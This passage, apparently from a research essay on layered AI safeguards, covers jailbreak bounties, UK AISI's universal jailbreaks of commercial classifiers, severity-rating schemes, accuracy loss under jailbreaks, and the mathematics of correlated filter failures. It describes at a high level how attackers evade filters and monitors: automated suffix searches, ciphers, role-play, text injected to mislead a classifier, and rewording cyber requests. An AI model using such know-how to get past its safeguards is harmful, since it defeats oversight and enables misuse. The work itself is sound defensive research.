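Unlike an ordinary stack, this arrangement fails if an attacker fools either filter. If the first misses a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of attacks and the second misses a share *p*<sub>2</sub> of those it receives, the share that gets through is

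*p*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>.

For example, if the first filter misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those the first flags, 6.9% of attacks get through. Anthropic limited this problem by setting the first filter to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier internal tests. Using two filters, together with other changes, made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single exchange filter.

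No attacker in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions from this system. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether a bounty programme finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part and what tools they have.

The final version uses an activation probe for the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it, and none got answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unguarded model's. Anthropic's employees wrote the paper, so outside tests are a useful check.

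### Every system broken, but more slowly

UK AISI has spent two years red-teaming the safeguards of leading AI companies and reports that it has jailbroken every model it tested. In his talk, Davies also reports a 100% success rate across leading models but says that attacks have become significantly harder.

Over several generations of models, the time the team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This is progress, but several hours of expert work is still a low barrier for a well-funded attacker. The thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounty programme are not directly comparable, because they add up the time of many people, most of whom failed, while this figure is the time a skilled team took to succeed.

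The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version UK AISI received had a configuration problem, so the team couldn't verify how effective the final safeguards were.

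In 2026, UK AISI's automated method produced universal attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. On harmful questions the method had not used, the attacks had average scores of 68% and 75.6%, respectively. These scores measure how many of the required technical details the answers contained, not attack success rates. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

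The automated part of the attack defeated only the filters. The testers got past the model's own refusals with a basic jailbreak written by a person, and UK AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the filters. This suggests that the filters provided most of the protection. Because this was a composed attack, with a different method for each layer, it isn't evidence that the model and the filters share a weakness.

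UK AISI also ran the attack from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. Testers of Anthropic's original two-filter design sent close to 660,000 queries in total. Repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned long before it sent that many, so UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

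Bans should make this kind of search much harder, but they are less useful against someone who obtains a finished universal attack, because such an attack could work with few queries. Sharing a filter across several products makes this worse, because an attack that beats the filter can work on all of them.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that attacks transfer between deployed models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, ran the UK AISI method once against the company's deployed classifiers. The resulting attacks escaped blocking on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts across three Claude models. They transferred this well largely because the same classifier scored the exchanges from all three models.

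### GPT-5.6 Sol under fixed and expert attacks

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI's testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. These results come from *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card for the model by the security vendor Penligent.

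The jailbreaks supported long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that UK AISI reported.

The two results are compatible. FAR.AI tested the model after launch, so its combinations may have met safeguards that OpenAI had already strengthened in response to UK AISI. More importantly, FAR.AI didn't adjust its combinations in response to the model's answers, whereas expert testers can learn from each refusal. A model can resist a large collection of known techniques and still fail after a few hours of skilled attack. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) similarly warns that meeting FAR.AI's minimum standard doesn't make a model secure.

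OpenAI's repairs may not stop reworded versions of those attacks. Every pre-launch round produced new universal jailbreaks, which suggests that earlier fixes did not remove the underlying weakness, though the testers may have found a different weakness each time.

Newer models show lower attack success rates on another collection of attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from public competitions to estimate the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its estimates for chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

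If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak. But the example shows why a system with a low attack success rate per attempt also needs a defence that limits the number of attempts.

Neither kind of test provides much evidence about transfer between companies' systems, because an expert who breaks every system may have built a new attack for each one. In a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a guest says that some jailbreaks transferred directly from small open-weight models to leading systems. Meade and colleagues mostly failed to find this kind of transfer with optimised suffixes. The episode's summary gives no success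 rate, so the guest's account is only an anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume that the suffix result applies to every kind of jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though the US government's reaction was the more direct cause. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found it could get the model to do restricted security work by rewording the request. The US government then restricted exports of Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos models, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks.

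The jailbreak appears to have been minor. Less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, found the same security holes when given the same kind of prompt. This mainly shows that an attacker could have got the same help from other models. It doesn't show that the jailbreak transferred, because a model that performs a task it never learned to refuse hasn't been jailbroken.

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because the same work can help an attacker or a defender. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it explained that whether work is legitimate or harmful often depends on who is doing it and with what authority, but the text of a request may not include either fact.

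If a request to test a system looks legitimate, several safeguard layers could fail together without any clever disguise. An input filter, the model and an output filter may all pass the request because they all lack information about who the user is. An access control that checks the user's identity would not have this weakness. Anthropic lists access controls among Fable 5's safeguards, along with classifiers, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

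For the redeployed model, Anthropic widened what it calls a safety margin, so the filters also block many requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more reworded requests, but it hinders defenders doing ordinary security work.

### How companies rate a jailbreak

The Fable 5 case also showed that there was little agreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and don't guarantee action. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which submits such reports, so he has an interest in how companies handle them.

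In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a common rating system. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as an industry body in 2023. The system covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- **Capability gain** is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools and models.
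- **Capability scope** is the range of tasks it unlocks. A jailbreak scores 3 if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack task.
- **Ease of deployment** is how little skill and human effort it takes to use.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily someone could find it. A technique that anyone can look up scores 3.

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The Forum combines them into a final rating from low to critical. The capability gain score limits how far the others can move that rating. The Forum has asked for comments by 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system before then.

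None of the four scores measures how many models a jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that unlocks two kinds of task on one company's model can get the maximum score for scope, while one that unlocks a single task on every leading model gets a lower one. Working on many models might indirectly raise a jailbreak's score for ease of discovery, since it is then more likely to become public.

Working on many models could even lower a jailbreak's rating, because the Forum measures capability gain against what attackers can already get, including from other models with weaker safeguards. Suppose one jailbreak works equally well on five similar models. If the comparison for each model includes the other four in their jailbroken state, each company could conclude that the jailbreak adds little. A weakness common to the whole industry would then get a lower rating than the same weakness in one model.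 The Forum could avoid this by comparing each model only with tools that the jailbreak doesn't affect.

Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, which also scores breadth by counting tasks and types of attack rather than models. The draft uses Log4Shell, a software vulnerability disclosed in December 2021, to show how the baseline moves. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect it.

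Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers may raise a jailbreak's rating if it combines with other known flaws to create a greater risk. This rule is useful for layered systems because an attack that beats only an input filter might look harmless in isolation but could be the missing part of an attack that combines several flaws.

A different score does count reach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, uses the formula

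score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*S* + 0.30*F*),

where *V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects the jailbreak works on and *F* the average quality of its answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores 6.95. If it affected only one company and one model, it would score 5.05.

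This score has the opposite gap, since it doesn't measure whether the answers give an attacker anything new. It also doesn't distinguish exact transfer from technique transfer.

### Does getting past the safeguards spoil the answer?

Heavily disguised requests are harder for a model to understand, so a request disguised well enough to pass more safeguard layers might get a less useful answer. Researchers call this loss of usefulness the jailbreak tax. Souly and colleagues, and later Nikolić and colleagues (2025), found that jailbreaks can make models perform worse.

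*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how two attacks that had got past the original filters affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each. The model got 74.2% right without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's ability to answer correctly.

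Zhu and colleagues then measured the loss for 28 jailbreaks on five science and biology tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would.

Jailbreaks cost Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, using maximum reasoning, lost only 7.7%. The more capable models could read ciphers that Haiku could not, and they lost almost no accuracy under most role-plays and other plain-language attacks. The researchers conclude that a safety case, a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to release, shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers much worse.

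That advice is sound, but the 7.7% average doesn't describe attacks that beat a whole stack. It covers all 28 jailbreaks, and most of them hardly ever got past Anthropic's current classifier. The ones that did had very different costs:

| Type of attack | Prompts not blocked by the classifier | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's automated method | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| An attack that injects instructions aimed at the classifier | 84% on two of three models | 10–14% |
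| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |

Complex ciphers therefore substantially reduced the accuracy of even capable models. The UK AISI method largely avoided this loss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its added text misleads the classifier without altering the question, so the model can ignore that text and answer normally. They also found that attacks that lowered the classifier's score further did not reduce accuracy further.

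The "not blocked" figures probably overstate success, because a prompt counts as not blocked even if the model refused it, since a refusal contains nothing harmful for a classifier to block. The figures also come from only 25 harmful prompts.

More layers may still worsen the answers an attacker gets, because an attack with more parts tends to be longer. Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more text caused larger losses in answer quality (rank correlation 0.69). McKenzie and colleagues' composed attack also made some answers less useful. But the loss depends on whether a part of the attack changes the question itself, so defenders can't assume that each extra layer will make the answer worse.

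Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks, where small mistakes can accumulate. Accuracy fell more on tests that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. But UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public cybersecurity tests. The jailbreaks differed, so the most likely explanation is that only some attacks interfere with long tasks.

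### Results that companies don't publish

Results for deployed systems, such as the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities found in 695,000 queries, usually describe the whole stack as one unit. They are enough to judge whether a product is safe today, but they can't show whether its layers fail together.

Suppose, for simplicity, that these numbers gave an ordinary pass rate of about 0.0019%. Three independent layers that each passed 2.7% of attacks would produce that rate. So would one layer that passed 0.0019% of attacks and two that stopped none of the rest. Both systems would have the same published result, but the second would be far more fragile, because a single new attack that beat its one good layer would defeat the whole system.

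Zhu and colleagues come closest to giving results for each layer, because they report how often attacks evaded the classifier. They don't combine this with how often the model gave a harmful answer to the same prompts, so readers can't calculate a conditional pass rate from their figures.

Anthropic could collect the missing data with little new infrastructure. It has already run its newest filters on real traffic without letting them block anything. Developers could do the same during red-team tests, recording every layer's result for each attack even after one layer has flagged it. They would have to let the model answer inside a closed test system so that the output filter had a response to classify.

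They could also rerun old attacks. The discovery rates for Anthropic's three designs don't show how many of the 13 attacks on the first design would still have worked on the later ones. Rerunning those attacks would show whether the new filters still had many of the old weaknesses or whether attackers had found mostly new ones.

It is reasonable to worry that publishing test results could help attackers. UK AISI withheld its attack strings, code and some details of its method, and McKenzie and colleagues showed how much an attacker gains from knowing which layer blocked a request. Totals for each combination of layers wouldn't reveal any prompts, but attackers might use them to choose which layer to target first. A company that considered the totals too sensitive could give them to an outside tester, who could publish only whether the layers failed together more often than expected by chance.

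## Experiments that make models and defences differ

If safeguard layers fail together because they are alike, developers could try to make them different. Researchers first tested this idea on image classifiers, between 2017 and 2020. They added detectors to classifiers, combined several weak defences and trained groups of networks to disagree. In nearly every case, an attacker who targeted all the parts at once could still defeat the combined system.

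### Detectors added to a classifier

A detector is a program that runs alongside an image classifier and judges whether someone has tampered with the image. It resembles a filter around a language model because the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same input. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them.

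One was a neural network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. On MNIST digits, it caught 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know it was there. Carlini and Wagner then attacked it knowingly by merging the classifier and the detector into one function. The classifier gives each of its *N* labels a score, *Z*<sub>1</sub> to *Z*<sub>N</sub>, and the detector gives the image a score *D*, which is positive if it suspects an attack. The merged function keeps the label scores and adds one more, for the label "adversarial":

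*Z*<sub>N+1</sub> = (*D* + 1) × max(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>N</sub>).

As long as the highest label score is positive, the new label scores highest when *D* is above zero, but not when it is below. An attacker can therefore run an ordinary search on the merged function, and any image that gets the chosen wrong label gets past both parts. The attack always succeeded, and the average size of the change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

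Some detectors did better on simple images. One compared the network's internal representation of an image with its representations of ordinary images. On MNIST, it raised the change an attacker had to make to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 it was useless, rating the adversarial image as more ordinary than the original in 80% of cases.

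### Several weak defences together

Detectors that are weak alone might cover one another's gaps when combined. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this on three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, using samples of up to 100 images.

The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three answers differ too much. Its designers chose the two alterations to complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. He et al. found an adversarial version of every image. The table gives the average change needed.

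| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.60 |

On MNIST, the combination required a change 23% larger than colour reduction alone did. On CIFAR-10 it required a smaller change than colour reduction alone, which is unexpected because an image that gets the same wrong answer from all three copies must also get it from the copy with fewer colours. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked, so these averages are upper limits on the size of the change an attacker needs.

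The second combination had one general classifier and a group of specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. Its designers assumed that no attacker could fool all of them at once. He et al. made every relevant classifier agree on a randomly chosen wrong label, though the average change to the image was 81% larger than for a single network.

The third is the closest to a stack of safeguards, because any one of three unrelated detectors could reject the image. On CIFAR-10, evading all three raised the average change to the image from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. He and colleagues also tested images made to evade one detector against the other two, and the table shows how often those images passed.

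| Made to evade | Detector reading the image | Detector reading inner layers | Detector comparing representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reading the image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Detector reading inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Detector comparing representations | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that this transfer explains why combining the detectors added so little. The table only partly supports this explanation. Carlini and Wagner had found the detector in the last column useless on CIFAR-10, so its figures are probably high because it missed almost every attack, not because it shared the others' weaknesses. Only about half of the attacks transferred between the other two detectors.

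An attacker who targeted only one of those two would therefore have failed against the other about half the time. But the attack that beat the combination of all three detectors was optimised against them together, so it didn't depend on transfer.

### Networks trained to disagree

The detectors in that experiment differed only because different people had built them. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, instead trained three networks together to differ from one another. The networks formed an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged into one answer.

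The researchers couldn't reward the networks for giving different answers, because some would then have to be wrong. Instead, they rewarded the networks for dividing probability differently among the wrong answers. For a picture of a dog, every network should give "dog" the highest probability, but one might divide the rest among car, frog and ship while another divides it among plane, truck and cat. A change to the picture that makes the first network answer "frog" should then be less likely to fool the second.

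To measure this, Pang and colleagues take each network's probabilities for the wrong labels and scale that list to a length of 1. If the lists form the columns of a matrix *M*, then

diversity = det(*M*<sup>T</sup>*M*).

For two networks, the diversity is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 when their second guesses are identical and 1 when those guesses have no labels in common. The training also rewarded spreading the ensemble's averaged probabilities more evenly over the labels (higher entropy).

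On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the new ensemble was as accurate as one trained normally. Under a standard ten-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, it was 48.4% accurate, compared with 23.4% for the normal ensemble. Pang and colleagues also reported that attacks made on one network fooled the others much less often.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from diversity. The entropy reward alone produced about four-fifths of the gain, raising accuracy under the same attack to 43.2%, but Pang and colleagues found that this version was also more diverse than a normal ensemble.

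The gain disappeared under a stronger attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 published defences, including this one. They doubted the result partly because the ensemble had apparently outperformed adversarial training under one attack, which seemed unlikely. They also noticed that the original attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed change, and so had probably stopped too early.

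Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and trying three times on each image cut it to 7%. A different kind of search, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, eventually reduced it to zero. The allowed change to each pixel was the same throughout.

Two other ensembles did no better. In one, each network learned a different way of splitting the ten classes into two groups, which was meant to stop attacks from transferring between networks. Its reported accuracy of 57% fell to under 5%. Much of its apparent strength came from an unstable calculation that made the gradients unreliable, an example of the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues had described. The other ensemble took a majority vote of three networks that stored numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr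 and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 1.5% by averaging the three outputs and attacking the average.

They conclude only that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that such techniques are worthless. They didn't remeasure transfer between the members of each ensemble, so Pang and colleagues may well have reduced transfer even if the ensemble failed.

### Why low transfer didn't protect the ensembles

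A transfer test uses an attack made on one network without considering the others, but someone attacking an ensemble has no reason to ignore any of its networks.

The cost of attacking the members together can be estimated with the earlier rule for small steps. Suppose *K* networks are equally sensitive and the gradients of every pair have a cosine of *c*. A step that raises one network's loss by 1 then raises each of the others' by only *c*. If the attacker takes a step of the same length along the average of all the gradients, every network's loss rises by

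√((1 + (*K* − 1)*c*) / *K*).

When the gradients of three networks are all at right angles, *c* is zero, and an attack on one network has no effect on the others. The joint step still raises each loss by 0.58. A joint step 1.7 times as long affects each network as much as a separate attack would. With ten such networks, the step has to be 3.2 times as long to do the same.

The joint attack fails completely only if the gradients cancel. For three networks, this requires a cosine similarity of −0.5 between each pair of gradients, so that any change that fools one network tends to make the others more confident of the right answer. That is much harder to achieve than mere disagreement. How the ensemble combines answers can make the attacker's task easier still. A majority vote among three networks is wrong when two of them are wrong, and an average can be wrong if one network is confidently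 wrong. A stack of safeguards in which any layer can block the attack is stricter, because the attacker must get past every layer.

This estimate is only a guide, because it treats curved surfaces as flat, but it suggests how much protection many defences could add. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes an ensemble of many weak defences, each a classifier trained on images altered in a different way, because no two or three alterations worked against every attack. If the gradients of a hundred defences were at right angles to each other, the attacker would need a step ten times as long as for one defence. Even a small similarity between the defences would limit this gain. If every pair of gradients had a cosine of 0.1, the attacker would never need a step more than about 3.2 times as long, however many defences were added.

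The attackers in these re-evaluations could see every network's weights, which people attacking a commercial system usually can't. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) argues that if diversity training reduces transfer, attacks made on a proxy should fail. Low transfer between the ensemble's members doesn't imply this, because a proxy trained to imitate the ensemble's answers would copy the behaviour of the whole group, and the group wasn't trained to differ from that proxy.

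### Filters from the same family as the model

Developers sometimes build a filter from the same family of open models as the model it protects, and such a filter might miss the attacks that fool the model.

McKenzie and colleagues guarded a Qwen3 model with either a prompted Qwen3 filter or a prompted Gemma 2 filter, which allows a rough comparison. The two stronger attacks in their tests succeeded more often with the Qwen3 filter.

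This is consistent with models from the same family being more likely to share failures, but Gemma 2 may simply be a better filter for any model. Coming from a different family wasn't enough, since Llama Guard 4 is unrelated to Qwen and stopped few of the persuasion attacks.

Researchers would need to test both filters on at least two models to isolate the effect of model family. Suppose the Qwen3 filter missed 30% of the attacks that beat a Qwen3 model but only 10% of those that beat a Gemma 2 model, while the Gemma 2 filter showed the opposite pattern. Shared family would then be the likely cause of the higher miss rates. If the Gemma 2 filter missed fewer attacks on both models, it would be the better filter overall. The filters should also have the same prompt or the same fine-tuning data, since differences in these could matter more than family.

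There is better evidence that attacks can transfer from one family of filter to another. McKenzie and colleagues' attack transferred from Qwen3 filters to Gemma 2 filters with a 33% success rate, even though the two sets of filters used different companies' models and different prompts.

How much those differences reduced transfer is unknown, because the researchers did not develop the same attack on a second proxy that used Gemma 2 filters. Their attack that used feedback from the target succeeded 71% of the time, but it is a poor substitute for that test because it also used 507 GPU-hours of computing time, compared with 15 for the transferred attack. The transferred attack might have done better with a longer search.

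### Filters that read activations

A filter can also monitor different data from the other layers. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and internal activations as well as its text. They argue that activation monitors are often harder to bypass than text filters because activation monitors are tied to the model's own computation.

A text filter that can't decode a request written in cipher may treat it as nonsense. The model has to decode the request to answer it, so an activation probe might detect the harmful meaning inside the model. A developer would benefit from using both layers because they would fail on different inputs.

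But because a probe reads the model's activations, it also depends on how the model represents a request. If a role-play leads the model to represent a harmful request as harmless fiction, the probe has only that representation to work from. So although a probe adds something new to the stack, it may be less independent of the model than a text filter is. Bailey and colleagues, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, showed that attackers can find inputs that produce harmless-looking activations and still get harmful answers.

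In an older experiment on image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a detector that read a network's inner layers, each on a different half of the training data. On MNIST, attacks made to evade one copy also evaded the other 84% of the time, and larger changes to the images raised the rate to 98%. The attacker knew the classifier but had never seen the second detector. Retraining a probe on new data may therefore do little to stop attacks made on an older version, although the detector was a neural network and many probes are simpler.

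### Independent filters and private filters

The *AI Security Leaderboard* report advises developers to "use independent input and output filters", but it doesn't explain what they should be independent of. "Independent" could mean separate from each other, separate from the model, or only that each filter can block a request by itself. The report is more specific about coverage, saying that filters should handle common encodings, read text inside images and check the whole conversation.

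Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land after losing one engine. The comparison holds if the layers fail independently, but they could share a cause of failure, as two engines do when the fuel runs out. The tests can't show whether this is true of any system, because the researchers attacked each company's system as a whole. They base their recommendation on defences that companies already use and on their own experience of red-teaming. The advice is sensible, but they haven't tested it by comparing independent filters with similar ones.

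McKenzie and colleagues are more specific about how filters should differ, but their aim is to make them unlike any proxy an attacker could obtain. They advise companies not to release their filters, or closely related ones, as downloadable models or public moderation services. They also expect a filter to resist transferred attacks better if the developer fine-tunes it on private data or starts from a private base model.

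A private filter can share weaknesses with the other layers. If a company built its model and both its filters from one secret base model, outsiders would have no good proxy to practise on, but the three layers might have many weaknesses in common. Another company could use three unrelated open models, whose weaknesses might differ a great deal, but an attacker could download all three and practise on an exact copy of the stack. The first company would be better protected against attacks developed on other models, and the second against a trick that happens to fool one layer, since the other layers might still stop it.

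McKenzie and colleagues infer the value of private data and private base models from a transfer result that involved only filters made from public models. Carlini and Wagner tested private data more directly, using image classifiers. They gave the attacker one half of the MNIST training images and the defender the other half, and each trained a classifier with an extra label for adversarial images. Attacks made on the attacker's classifier fooled the defender's 98% of the time.

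Keeping the data private forced the attacker to make changes more than twice as large, averaging 5.3 compared with 2.26 when the attacker could see the defended classifier itself. This matters little unless the attacker has to keep the changes small, in which case the attack might fail. Text has no obvious equivalent of these larger changes, though an attacker might need a longer prompt or get a less useful answer.

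The two halves of MNIST were also random samples of the same collection. A company's private data could contain kinds of attack that no public collection includes, and a filter trained on that data might differ more from an attacker's proxy than Carlini and Wagner's two classifiers did from each other. Even then, keeping the data private would mainly hinder attackers who rely on a proxy. UK AISI developed its attacks on commercial filters by querying the filters directly, so it didn't need to know what data or base model the companies had used.

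## What probability and theory say about several layers

Two safeguard layers are rarely fully independent or fully alike, so developers need to know how much protection a second layer adds when the two are partly independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows why layers are attractive. If safety depends on one technique that fails 1% of the time, the chance of failure is 1%. If it depends on ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and harm requires all ten to fail, the chance is one in ten billion. But that figure assumes the techniques fail independently. If 1% of cases defeated all ten, using them together would be no safer than using the single technique.

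### Two filters that each pass 5% of attacks

Suppose an input filter and an output filter each pass 5% of a set of attacks. For each attack, let *A* be 1 if it passes the input filter and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be the same for the output filter. The averages of *A* and *B* are the pass rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. The product *A* × *B* is 1 only when the attack passes both filters, so its average is the joint pass rate *P*. By definition, the correlation between *A* and *B* is

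ρ = (*P* − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

which rearranges to

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Multiplying the pass rates is therefore correct only when the correlation is zero, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out in a study of combined jailbreak defences. For the two 5% filters, the product is 0.25% and the square root is 4.75%, which gives these results:

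| Correlation | Joint pass rate | Share passing the second filter among attacks that passed the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 (complete overlap) | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 may sound moderate, but it makes the joint pass rate more than ten times what multiplication predicts.

Even if nobody has measured the correlation, the separate pass rates still limit *P*. *P* can't exceed the smaller rate, because every attack that passes both filters passes each one. It also can't fall below zero or below *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1. For the two 5% filters, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. Separate tests guarantee only that the stack blocks at least as large a share of attacks as its best layer.

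Correlations are hard to compare when the filters have different pass rates. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the smaller rate, setting *P* equal to *p*<sub>1</sub> in the formula gives the highest possible correlation:

ρ<sub>max</sub> = √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))).

If one filter passes 1% of attacks and another passes 20%, the correlation between their failures can be at most 0.20. At that maximum, every attack that beats the stricter filter also beats the other, although a reader might take 0.20 to mean the filters are nearly independent.

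With more layers, a shared weakness sets a floor. Suppose a share γ of attacks passes every layer for some common reason, and the rest pass each layer independently at a rate ε. The joint pass rate for *k* layers is then

γ + (1 − γ)ε<sup>*k*</sup>.

If γ is 1% and ε is about 4%, each layer lets through 5% of attacks. Two layers together let through 1.16% and three let through 1.01%, and adding more layers never brings the rate below 1%. If the layers failed independently, three would let through 0.0125%. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact" and uses a bound of this kind to argue for layers from different vendors, with different training data.

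### Where multiplication worked and where it failed

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, checked the multiplication directly on safeguards that read each action an AI agent proposes, such as a command to delete a database, and decide whether to let it run. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text for patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. The table shows how often both layers in each of two pairs missed the same dangerous action, out of 560.

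| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted by multiplying | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

By the formula above, the two judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers",

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. This is the number of independent layers, each missing a share *g*, that would produce the observed result. It comes to about 2.1 for the rules with a judge and 1.3 for the two judges, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent layer.

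Software engineers encountered the same problem much earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of the same program fail independently. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Nogueira and colleagues later tested programs written by 12 language models. Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

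A layer's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, the layer's miss rate fell by 20%. But the new rules made no difference to the stack, because they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

The good result for rules with a judge calls for caution because it rests on seven joint misses. The true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rules' developers had also used one of the three collections of test actions to tune the rules and had added rules after seeing failures on another. On the third collection, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, and their errors were about midway between being independent of the judges' errors and overlapping with them completely. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, and Yang warns that someone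 who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

### Attackers choose their attacks

Errors can coincide even when two layers have nothing in common, simply because some attacks are better disguised than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and pass each filter 1% of the time, while the other 10% are well disguised and pass each filter 41% of the time. Within each group, the filters' errors are independent. Each filter still passes 5% of all attacks:

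0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

But the joint pass rate is

0.9 × (1%)<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × (41%)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.7%,

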